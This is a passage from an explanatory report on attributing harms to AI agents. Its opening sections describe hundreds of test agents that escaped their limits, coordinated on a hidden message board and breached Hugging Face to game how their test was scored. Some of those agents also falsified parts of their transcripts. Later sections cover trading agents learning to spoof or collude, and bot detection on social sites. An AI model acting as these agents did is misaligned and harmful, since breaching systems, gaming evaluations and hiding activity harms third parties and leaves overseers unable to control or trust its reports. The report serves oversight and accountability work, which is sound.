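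OpenAI had missed earlier opportunities. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. On 5 July, after the package server had failed, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

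Connecting records can be difficult even when one organisation holds them all. By 17 July, OpenAI had records of the attack and recent evidence that its agents were escaping their restrictions, but nobody had connected the two. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

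Some evidence pointing to OpenAI was also public. In September, outside researchers found material from the attack on public websites and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of it. One item referred to OpenAI's internal package server, which led them to suspect a connection with Hugging Face. *Swarm traces* reports that Hugging Face confirmed the match with its own evidence but had not known about this collection. The material had been public for more than two months.

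By September the researchers knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, so they knew why a reference to OpenAI's server mattered. In July the same reference would have been only a lead, and it could have been a false flag, just as the hostname in Hugging Face's records could have been.

### Counting the actions and the agents

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, recovered 17,613 of the agent's actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. According to an extract in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed the actions from logs that the agent had left on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. The company describes these as the actions it was able to recover, so the full number may be higher.

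OpenAI's records made it possible to count agents as well as actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*) studied these records at OpenAI over six days on behalf of the evaluation organisation METR. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had created.

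An estimated 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved used the internal research model and 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, though a few might have used other models.

Some of these 700 agents contributed more than others. One found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board on 10 July. The next day, another was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it became an important coordinator. A third handed out about a tenth of all the work assigned on the board during its active periods, although most of that work concerned other projects. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 agents had received assignments that traced back to that third agent. Because the sample is small, the true proportion could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%.

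Each of these agents probably fails the but-for test for the whole breach. Hundreds of others were working on the same problem and copying one another's discoveries, so another agent might soon have found a way in. This redundancy matters less in California's lawsuit, which is against the agents' operator, OpenAI. If OpenAI had not run the tests, none of its agents would have attacked Hugging Face.

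### Inferring a motive

HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* examines more than 500 items that the agents left in public repositories and concludes that the agents seemed to be after the answers to their test. This is a reasonable inference, because what they took included private data related to cybersecurity tests.

Based on the agents' reasoning and messages, Wijk and colleagues instead think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many were already confident, correctly, that their tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, so a collection of legitimate solutions would have been of little use to them. The agents hoped to learn from records of other test runs how to get a passing score anyway.

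The agents also believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version had no such check. An outside investigator who knew this might have dismissed the agents' actual motive as pointless, so evidence of what the agents believed was more useful here than evidence of how the test worked.

The agents' messages are further evidence that concern with the scoring system drove most of the activity. They show the same concern as the agents' private reasoning, and other agents acted on them. But some of the 700 agents may have been looking for answers, and others seem to have joined largely to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and took part anyway.

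This complicates the strategic question of who was responsible and why. In the cases that Rid and Buchanan discuss, the organisation behind an attack normally has a motive, which can help investigators identify it. OpenAI had a reason to run a test but none to attack Hugging Face, so investigators would have been unlikely to identify it by looking at Hugging Face's enemies or competitors.

### Gaps in the record

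To check how complete their transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had parts missing, so the collection contained only a little over 90% of what the agents did there. Some agents also communicated through other services.

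The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. The estimates are adequate for charting the attack hour by hour, but less so for determining which of two agents acted first when they acted seconds apart. In a case of preemption, where one agent does the damage just before another would have, that order could determine which agent was the cause.

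OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control of the system that held the board, so the agents could have altered old messages first. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they saw no agent succeed in editing or deleting a message in the transcripts they had. But they had no transcripts of the agents that took control of the system, so they could not check what those agents did to the board. About 7% of the transcripts they examined were falsified in places, although all the cases they found were small.

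Other limits came from the arrangement with OpenAI, which was both the operator under investigation and the provider that held the records. OpenAI set the period, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones METR had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gave the investigators more data when they asked, and the investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not check OpenAI's separate account of the incident, so neither report confirms the other, although they agree on the main facts.

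### AI models as investigators

Both investigations used AI models to read the evidence. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

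Wijk and colleagues had even less chance of reading everything, because many of their 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens each, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to read them all.

The investigators delegated much of the work to agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of the analysis was wrong. For example, one agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of the mistakes for some time. They also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive.

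GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. This risk is smaller for a count of agents, which can be checked with an ordinary text search, than for a judgment about motive, which depends on which passages the model selected and how it summarised them. For judgments of this kind, an overseer would benefit from having a model from another developer repeat the analysis and having people read a random sample of the transcripts that neither model has chosen.

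## Attributing market moves to trading agents

Hugging Face and OpenAI needed luck to connect their records of the July attack. Connecting records depends less on luck in regulated stock markets, because firms must report their trades in standard formats to authorities that can combine them. Arbel and colleagues use finance's know-your-customer rules as a model for linking an AI's actions to a person. Authorities can usually find out which firm sold a share. It is harder to tell whether an AI model decided to sell, and harder still to tell how the sale affected the price.

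### What an order reveals about its sender

The EU's MiFID II rules require investment firms to report completed trades to a national regulator, and trading venues to keep a record of every order, including those that never lead to a trade.

A trade report identifies the firm, the buyer and the seller. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell, and field 59 identifies the one responsible for carrying out the trade. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the version of the rule that the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires each algorithm's identifier to be unique to one set of code or one trading strategy, and requires the firm to use it consistently. *Identification of the relevant parties*, a companion rule on trading venues' records, requires similar details for every order, along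 with the client behind it.

These fields leave out many AI agents. A firm fills in field 57 only when it trades for itself or has the client's permission to choose investments. If a customer's own agent decides what to buy and sends the order through a broker, the customer appears as the client and the agent may not appear. When both a person and an algorithm help carry out a trade, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) lets the firm determine which was primarily responsible, using criteria set in advance. ESMA (2020), the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm using another firm's algorithm enters its own person or algorithm in field 59. Some entries are also defaults. Interactive Brokers' *MiFIR Reporting* tells customers how to preset a decision-making algorithm for orders that don't name one.

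Even a correct algorithm code doesn't show whether the algorithm is a language model or ten lines of arithmetic. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor its main technical standard on algorithmic trading specifically addresses AI. If a model only suggests a trade and a person places the order by hand, the trade doesn't count as algorithmic. ESMA also warns that supervisors struggle to identify which strategy caused a disturbance when a firm runs several algorithms at once. In 2025 it considered revising the reporting fields but proposed no changes, and it now favours a phased reform of the whole reporting system.

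The US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) follows each order for a stock or listed option from its origin through every change, transfer between brokers, cancellation and trade. It recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Staff at the SEC, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator can use an anonymous customer ID to follow one customer across several brokers. Since January 2026 the system has not had to collect customers' names, so staff must get those separately. Under CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Alert 2026 01* (2026), brokers also stop reporting the names of authorised traders.

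CAT's "ALG" flag marks an instruction to use a trading algorithm, not a decision made by one. CAT NMS Plan's *How should Industry Members populate handling instructions for orders* tells brokers not to put the flag on the orders that the algorithm sends. For example, an order to sell 10,000 shares carries the flag if a person decides on the sale and asks the broker to spread it over an hour with an algorithm, but not if a language model decides on the sale and sends the broker an ordinary order.

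India comes closest to labelling the algorithm itself. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), from the securities regulator SEBI, requires an exchange-issued tag on every algorithmic order that arrives through a broker's programming interface. The framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026. Providers of "black box" algorithms, whose logic users can't see, must register a new algorithm whenever that logic changes. But *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), from India's National Stock Exchange, provides for a standard tag on customers' orders at rates of up to ten a second, so a language model that trades twice a day can carry the same tag as a simple homemade script.

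| Record | What it identifies | Who can read it | Does it reveal a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trade report | The firm, buyer and seller, and often the person or algorithm responsible | National regulators | No |
| EU venue's order record | The member, its client, and the person or algorithm responsible | The venue, and regulators on request | No |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | The brokers, an anonymous customer ID and every step of the order | The SEC, exchanges and the industry's self-regulator | No |
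| India's algorithm tag | A registered algorithm, or a generic category | Exchanges and brokers | No, although "black box" registration narrows the search |

To find out whether a language model made the decision behind an order, an overseer has to trace the order to the customer and then check the customer's logs or the model provider's. The order's precise timestamp can help match it to a model call.

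### From an order to a change in price

An order book lists the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price. With a record of every order, change and cancellation, investigators can rebuild the book as it stood at any moment.

Suppose buyers are waiting for 500 shares at $10.00, 300 at $9.99 and 1,000 at $9.98. An agent sells 1,000 shares at once. It uses up the bids at $10.00 and $9.99 and sells the last 200 shares at $9.98, so the best bid falls by two cents. If investigators remove the agent's order and replay the other orders, the best bid stays at $10.00.

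This comparison assumes that everyone else would have sent the same orders even without the sale. That is reasonable for the first few milliseconds but not over several minutes, because by then other traders have seen the sale and responded to it.

Researchers allow for these responses by estimating how much prices have moved, on average, after orders of a given size. A common rule of thumb is

impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q/V),

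where Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the typical daily price movement, and Y is a constant usually close to 1. If an agent sells 1% of the day's volume in a share that typically moves 2% a day, the rule predicts a fall of about 0.2%. Selling four times as much would only double the impact. The rule describes many past orders and can be badly wrong about a single one.

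### Event studies

Some agents move a price without trading, for example by publishing a false report. Economists measure the effect of news with an event study, which compares a share's return with what it would normally have been given the rest of the market that day. The difference is the abnormal return:

ARₜ = Rₜ − (α + βRₘₜ)

Here Rₜ is the share's return on day t and Rₘₜ is the market's return. The constants α and β are estimated from earlier days' returns. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's average return when the market is flat.

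Suppose an agent publishes a false story that a shipping company's fleet has failed its safety inspections. The share falls 9% on a day when the market falls 2%. Over the previous 120 trading days, α was 0 and β was 1.5, so the expected return was −3%:

AR = −9% − (0 + 1.5 × −2%) = −6%

The share's returns also vary around the prediction on ordinary days. If the standard deviation of that variation was 2%, the standard error of the abnormal return is roughly 2% as well. The abnormal return is then three standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9.9% to −2.1%, so something unusual almost certainly happened to the company that day.

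Whether a fall looks abnormal depends on the length of the window. Over five days the standard error grows to 2% × √5, or about 4.5%, so the same 6% fall would be well within the normal range. A window of a few minutes has much less noise, but it may miss slow reactions or begin after the news has leaked, as may have happened with the tariff rumour of April 2025.

Now suppose the shipping company lost its largest customer on the same morning. The abnormal return is still −6%, with a standard error of 2%, but it now measures the combined effect of both pieces of news. To separate them, an investigator might look at similar companies that lost a major customer. If their shares fell by 4% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5%, the estimate for the false story is −6% − (−4%) = −2%. Its standard error is √(2² + 2.5²), or 3.2%, so the confidence interval runs from about −8.3% to +4.3%,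 and the story may have caused most of the fall or none of it.

The battery maker's case has the same problem. The example assumed how much of the fall came from each piece of news, but an event study would have measured only the total. If the two announcements came an hour apart, minute-by-minute prices could help separate their effects, provided traders had finished reacting to the first before the second came.

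### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Investigators had nearly complete data on the futures market where the fall began, but researchers still disagree about what caused it.

Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, published the official account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm, the value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini, a future based on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price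 or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a position for only seconds, were among the first to buy these contracts. At 2:41 they began selling heavily, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. The E-mini fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

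CME, which runs the exchange, pointed out that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. For a market that typically moves 2% a day, the rule of thumb above predicts an impact of 2% × √0.013, or about 0.23%. The actual fall was more than twenty times as large, so the size of the sale alone can't explain it, but its speed might. The fund company sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas according to the official account it had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many.

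Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, used records that identified the account behind each trade. Of the 15,422 accounts that traded the E-mini on the day of the crash, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders. These accounts did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, which is evidence against the idea that they started the crash by suddenly behaving differently. Their usual behaviour could still have made the crash worse, since a strategy that is harmless in a calm market may do harm when few buyers are left.

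Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader. They alleged that on 6 May his program had placed large E-mini sell orders that he did not intend to execute. The orders made up 20% to 29% of waiting sell orders, and the program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. The CFTC said that Sarao had contributed to an imbalance between buyers and sellers that helped cause the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but neither offence required proof that he had caused the crash.

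Sarao's program had stopped at about 2:40 pm, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, rebuilt the order book and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the official explanation that a large sale in a fragile market caused it. Critics of the case against him also note that he used similar methods on many other days without a crash. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same methods could be harmless on most days and still help cause a crash when other conditions are in place.

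The data haven't settled the dispute because they record only what traders did. They don't show what the 16 high-frequency traders would have done if the fund had sold over five hours, or what buyers would have offered if they had never seen Sarao's orders. To simulate either scenario, investigators would need every firm's program, and they would still have to guess how the human traders would have reacted.

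Some of the disagreement is also about which cause to emphasise. The fast sale, the shortage of buyers and the rapid trading between firms may all have been necessary, and so all pass the but-for test. A regulator deciding whether to restrict selling programs will care most about the fast sale, while one that oversees high-frequency traders will care most about the rapid trading between firms.

### Why spoofing depends on intent

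Spoofing means placing an order that you intend to cancel before anyone can accept it. Suppose a trader wants to sell ten contracts at slightly above the current price. She places an order to buy 500 just below the current price, which makes demand look strong. Other traders raise their bids, and she sells them her ten contracts and cancels the large order.

Honest trading firms cancel most of their orders because they update their prices whenever the market moves, so cancelling is not suspicious in itself. A spoofer, unlike an honest trader, places an order already planning to cancel it. US law makes this plan the core of the offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the price moved. Older forms of manipulation are harder to prove, because the authorities generally have to show that the accused intended to create an artificial price and succeeded.

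In the first US criminal trial for spoofing, prosecutors inferred Michael Coscia's intent from his order statistics and the design of his trading program. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act like decoys. A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

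Neither kind of evidence works as well if an agent learned the strategy by itself. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, trained a trading agent in a simulated market with profit as its only reward, and the agent learned spoofing as its best strategy. Its fill rates might resemble Coscia's, but no programmer could testify to having been asked for decoys. When Byrd added a penalty for orders that resembled spoofing, the agent stopped and still made money, though less than before. An operator who knows of such a remedy and doesn't use it will find it harder to claim that the outcome was unavoidable.

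*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2023) describes another form of manipulation, by an agent that held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from market trades. The agent learned to make trades that lost money in the market but moved the benchmark enough to produce a larger gain on the contract. An investigator who looked only at its trades might have concluded that it was trading badly.

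Several things can stand in for intent in such cases:

- **What the operator knew.** Test results or alerts may have shown the pattern before the harm occurred. An operator who saw them and kept the agent running has made a choice of their own.
- **What the operator rewarded.** Training an agent on profit alone is not proof of a plan to manipulate, but it may be evidence of carelessness if others in the industry test for manipulation.
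- **What the agent wrote.** A language model may state in its reasoning that it is placing an order to mislead others. As with other agents, a stated plan is better evidence than the absence of one.
- **What the agent does when deception is impossible.** Investigators can rerun it in a simulated market where other traders can't see its large orders. If it stops placing them, their effect on other traders was probably the reason for them.

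The rerun comes closest to testing the purpose of the large orders, but it shows only what the agent's behaviour depended on. A court would still have to decide whether that dependence amounts to intent, and whose intent it would be.

The law can also focus on the orders' effects. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. A regulator can apply this rule to a learning agent without showing that anyone planned to mislead the market. But honest orders sometimes send misleading signals too, so the rule relies heavily on the exception to protect them.

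### Collusion without communication

Agents can also keep prices away from their competitive level together, without exchanging a message. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had simple learning programs set prices for competing products over and over again. Each program saw the prices from the previous round and learned by trial and error which choices paid best. To measure the result, the study used

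Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN),

where π is the programs' average profit, πN is the profit under ordinary competition and πM is the profit they would make by acting as a monopoly. Competition gives 0 and perfect collusion gives 1. With two programs, Δ was about 0.85 in the main experiment. It fell to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High prices don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn to compete. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. This looks like a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable, so the high prices depended partly on how each program would respond to the other.

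*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates learning programs that receive information about an asset's true value and repeatedly decide how much to trade. Trading aggressively reveals this information and moves the price against all of them, so they earn more if they all hold back. They learned to do so in two ways. When there was little random trading, a large price movement suggested that someone had traded too much, and the programs punished this by trading aggressively for a while. When there was a lot of random trading, they learned to avoid aggressive trades because a few had turned out badly by chance. Both strategies led to higher profits than competition would, and to prices that reflected less of the available information.

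The difference matters for attribution because forcing one program to deviate, as in the pricing study, would expose the punishment strategy but would trigger no punishment among programs that had merely become too cautious in the same way. Those programs could harm other investors just as much. Competition law usually requires an agreement, and they don't even make a threat that could be treated as one.

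Language models can reach similar results without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for later rounds, but the two could not communicate with each other. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, and higher when the prompt stressed long-term profit than when it mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. Neither prompt suggested collusion, so an investigator would have learned more by changing the wording and rerunning the agents than by searching the operators' instructions for a conspiracy.

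These experiments use small, simplified markets in which the same few programs interact thousands of times or face no other competitors. They show that agents can learn to collude, but not how often trading agents do so on real exchanges, where many more firms enter and leave.

### When many agents run on one model

Agents can move a market together without interacting strategically. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned in 2023 that many financial firms might come to depend on the same underlying model or data. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which language models traded against one another. The models followed their assigned strategies consistently, so Lopez-Lira warned that similar prompts could produce similar trades and destabilise prices.

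Suppose 200 funds use agents built on the same model. After a piece of bad news, 180 of the agents sell and the price collapses. The shared model is an obvious suspect, but the news might have led any sensible trader to sell. An investigator can compare these agents with 200 similar ones built on other models:

| Share of the other agents that sold | Extra sales linked to the shared model |
|---|---|
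| 85% | 90% − 85% = 5% of 200, or 10 sales |
| 30% | 90% − 30% = 60% of 200, or 120 sales |

In the first case, the model made little difference and the news accounts for most of the selling. In the second, the model accounts for about two-thirds of the selling. The comparison is fair only if the two groups had similar instructions, investments and information. Investigators can also compare how the same funds' agents reacted to similar news before and after a provider updated its model. They can't make either comparison from existing market records, because none of them identifies which model an agent used.

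If the model made the difference, that is a reason to blame the provider, because a change to the model would have changed the behaviour of all 200 agents. Each fund's degree of responsibility would be small, since the price would have collapsed even without its sale. But the provider didn't choose the trades, and may not have known that so many funds were using the model in this way. According to ESMA, an investment firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules.

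Holding a fund responsible for its agent's trades seems right when the fund made a mistake, such as failing to cap the size of the agent's orders. It works less well when the risk comes from many funds using the same agent, since a fund with a reasonable agent can't see how many others have it. Only the provider or a regulator could count them. It would make sense to hold funds responsible for their own trades and to give someone who can see across funds the duty to watch for concentration.

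### Did AI cause Bitcoin's fall in December 2026?

Bitcoin fell by about 25% in the first week of December 2026, amid fears that AI had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects it. Whether it is true that "AI caused the fall" depends on which step in the causal chain the claim is about.

The chain began when Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, which they confirmed on Saturday 5 December. According to the statement quoted in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026), researchers found the weaknesses in recent months "while testing unreleased models". The flaws had always existed, so the discovery didn't make Bitcoin less secure. It could affect the price only once somebody acted on it or talked about it.

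Several announcements and rumours then arrived close together. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve cryptography instead, as 凤凰网's *AI，杀死比特币？* (2026) explains. The US National Security Agency then urged a faster move to quantum-resistant methods. Social media comments by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, and the investor Martin Shkreli added to the alarm, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026). Shkreli had spread a claim, which OpenAI researchers denied, that OpenAI could make ordinary computers as efficient as quantum ones at the relevant mathematics.

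On 3 December, Bitcoin fell by as much as 14%, its largest one-day drop since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Other prices that day support the idea that fear about cryptography caused the fall. 凤凰网 reports that shares in the quantum computing company IonQ rose more than 20% and shares in Cloudflare and another security company rose more than 13%, while shares in the cryptocurrency company Coinbase fell more than 9%. A general loss of confidence in markets would not normally produce that pattern.

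An event study would confirm that the week was unusual. If Bitcoin's daily returns had a standard deviation of 2.5%, the standard error for seven days would be about 6.6%, and a fall of 25% would be nearly four times that. But the study couldn't separate the effects of the research papers, the agency's warning and the rumours, which all came within the same few days. Using other cryptocurrencies as the benchmark wouldn't help, because the same fears had affected them. An index of them fell about 22% that week, which would leave Bitcoin with an abnormal return of only about −3%.

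The joint statement, at least, did not start the fall. Most of the week's loss came before it, and the price then rose from about $41,400 to $44,600. (Tangermann thinks the statement did little to help, but gives a later price of about $46,500, which is 12% above the low.)

Traders' reactions also triggered further trades. Many had borrowed to bet on Bitcoin, and exchanges automatically close such positions when losses grow too large. 凤凰网科技 reports more than $4.48 billion of these forced closures across cryptocurrencies in 24 hours, including $3.66 billion in bets that prices would rise. Like the bank in the battery-maker example, the exchanges responded to the price, not the news behind it.

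AI should not be blamed for all of Bitcoin's decline either. By Tangermann's figures, the price had fallen more than 40% since early September, but only 20% in the latest week. That implies a price of at least $77,500 in early September and about $58,000 a week before the article. More than 60% of the dollar loss therefore came before the week of the panic.

The discovery was probably a but-for cause of much of that week's fall, because it appears to have prompted the agency's warning, without which the rumours would have been far less credible. It is much less clear how far the price would have fallen if traders had borrowed less or Shkreli had kept quiet. AI agents may also have done some of the selling, but published reports don't identify the sellers. The US audit trail wouldn't show whether they did either, because it covers shares in funds that hold Bitcoin but not trades in Bitcoin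 itself.

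## Attributing social effects to AI agents

An overseer who suspects that agents have shifted public opinion has less data than one studying a market, because nobody records people's beliefs the way markets record the price of every trade. Suppose agents post 5,000 comments on a local forum against a city's planned tram line, and support for the line falls from 55% to 49% in the polls. A newspaper then reports that AI agents have turned the city against the tram.

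The newspaper is claiming that agents wrote the comments, that residents saw them, and that residents changed their minds because of them. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next, though people often present it as if it did. 5,000 comments could have had 200 readers, and support could have fallen because the council announced that the line would cost twice as much as planned.

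### Detecting agents' accounts

Detection software measures an account's behavior, such as how regularly it posts, how many hours a day it is active and how much it repeats itself. Suppose the forum has 100,000 accounts and agents run 2,000 of them. If the software catches 90% of the agents' accounts and wrongly flags 3% of people's, it will flag 1,800 agents and 2,940 people. A flagged account is therefore more likely to belong to a person than to an agent. The same base-rate problem affects searches for canaries.

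An overseer who only wants to know how common agents are can correct for these errors:

share of agents = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here that is (4.74% − 3%) / (90% − 3%), or 2%, which is correct. So software that is too unreliable to justify suspending anyone can still accurately estimate the share of agents in a population, provided the overseer knows its error rates on accounts like these. If agents learn to evade the software, its detection rate falls and the estimate will be too low.

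### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook is meant to admit only AI agents, but a post there does not prove that an agent was involved. In early 2026, the site's agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and declare humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that a leaked database linked the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human accounts, and that a security flaw let people post directly as any agent.

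The study applied its timing measure to two weeks of posts. Of the accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to count as autonomous, 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human intervention, and the rest were unclear. However, 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify. Together with the unclear accounts, they make up about 88% of the total.

Nobody knows the true status of these accounts, so the study's main check is a natural experiment. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and operators then had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that people were actively running the irregular accounts. But the share of regular accounts also rose, from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. The study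 attributes this rise to regular agents not needing to be set up again, which contradicts its statement that every agent had to log in again.

The shutdown could also make a regular account look irregular. If an agent posts every four hours except for one 44-hour gap, its score over ten intervals is 1.5, above the threshold of 1.0 for human intervention. An analyst would have to leave out the gap to avoid this.

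The study also looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that attracted attention. Three of these accounts posted at irregular intervals, one was in the unclear range, and the study could not classify the other two by timing. This undermines the claim that agents came up with these ideas independently, but it doesn't prove that people wrote the posts. An operator can prompt an agent at irregular times and still leave the wording to it. An agent that posts regularly may also be writing about topics its operator chose in its configuration file.

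Software can also look for accounts that act together. Four Moltbook accounts produced about 32% of the comments in the study's initial data, nearly all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The study concludes that one person controlled all four. The timing is strong evidence of automation, but unrelated scripts that respond to every new post could also comment within seconds of each other. The four accounts' comments were also more varied than usual, which the study acknowledges is evidence against a single operator.

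Some research assumes that agents are present. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of Moltbook, acknowledges that it did not check whether all the accounts were non-human. It therefore limits its findings to text that looks as if an agent wrote it.

### Estimating how much text AI wrote

Where there is no useful account data, researchers can estimate the AI-written share of a large body of text from its vocabulary. Suppose a certain word appears in 1% of sentences by people and 21% of sentences by AI. It appears in 3% of the sentences on the tram forum. If α is the share that AI wrote, then

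3% = (1 − α) × 1% + α × 21%,

so α is 10%.

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), an early study of peer reviews at AI conferences, applies this idea to whole documents. It estimates how likely each document xᵢ would be if a person had written it, P(xᵢ), and if AI had, Q(xᵢ). It then chooses the α that makes the whole collection most likely, by maximising

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)].

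An accurate estimate for the forum would be of little use for judging any one sentence. In the example, a sentence containing the word has a 70% chance of being AI-written (0.10 × 0.21 / 0.03). A sentence without it still has an 8% chance, and 79% of the AI-written sentences don't contain it.

The estimate also depends on knowing how people in that setting normally write. If the forum's human users already used the word in 2% of their sentences, α would be only about 5%. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) tested this on scientific abstracts from 2021, when few researchers, if any, wrote with language models. With one standard for human writing across all countries and fields, the method attributed an average of 4.4% of the text to AI. The figure was 17% in economics and management and below 1% in mathematics. Separate standards for each country and field made the estimates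 far more consistent, but the average stayed at 4% to 5%. An estimate of 5% for a new collection may therefore mean no AI use at all.

The error can be even larger. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, tested a similar method that gave average estimates of 14.9% for human text and 88.8% for AI text. An analyst could correct a raw estimate of 40% in the same way as the count of accounts: (40 − 14.9) / (88.8 − 14.9), or about 34%.

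Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made a similar correction for web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, using trained detectors rather than word counts. They sampled 5.1 million pages and used those from before 2022 to measure how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing. They estimate that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 web archive contained text written or edited by AI, with a margin of error of less than two percentage points.

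A detector's flag on a single text is much weaker evidence. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its 2026 winner under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. A watermark could be stronger evidence, but only if the model's provider had added one.

Neither kind of estimate shows that an agent published anything. If a resident polishes a comment with a chatbot and then posts it, the comment adds to the AI-written share of the forum even though a person posted it.

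### From presence to exposure

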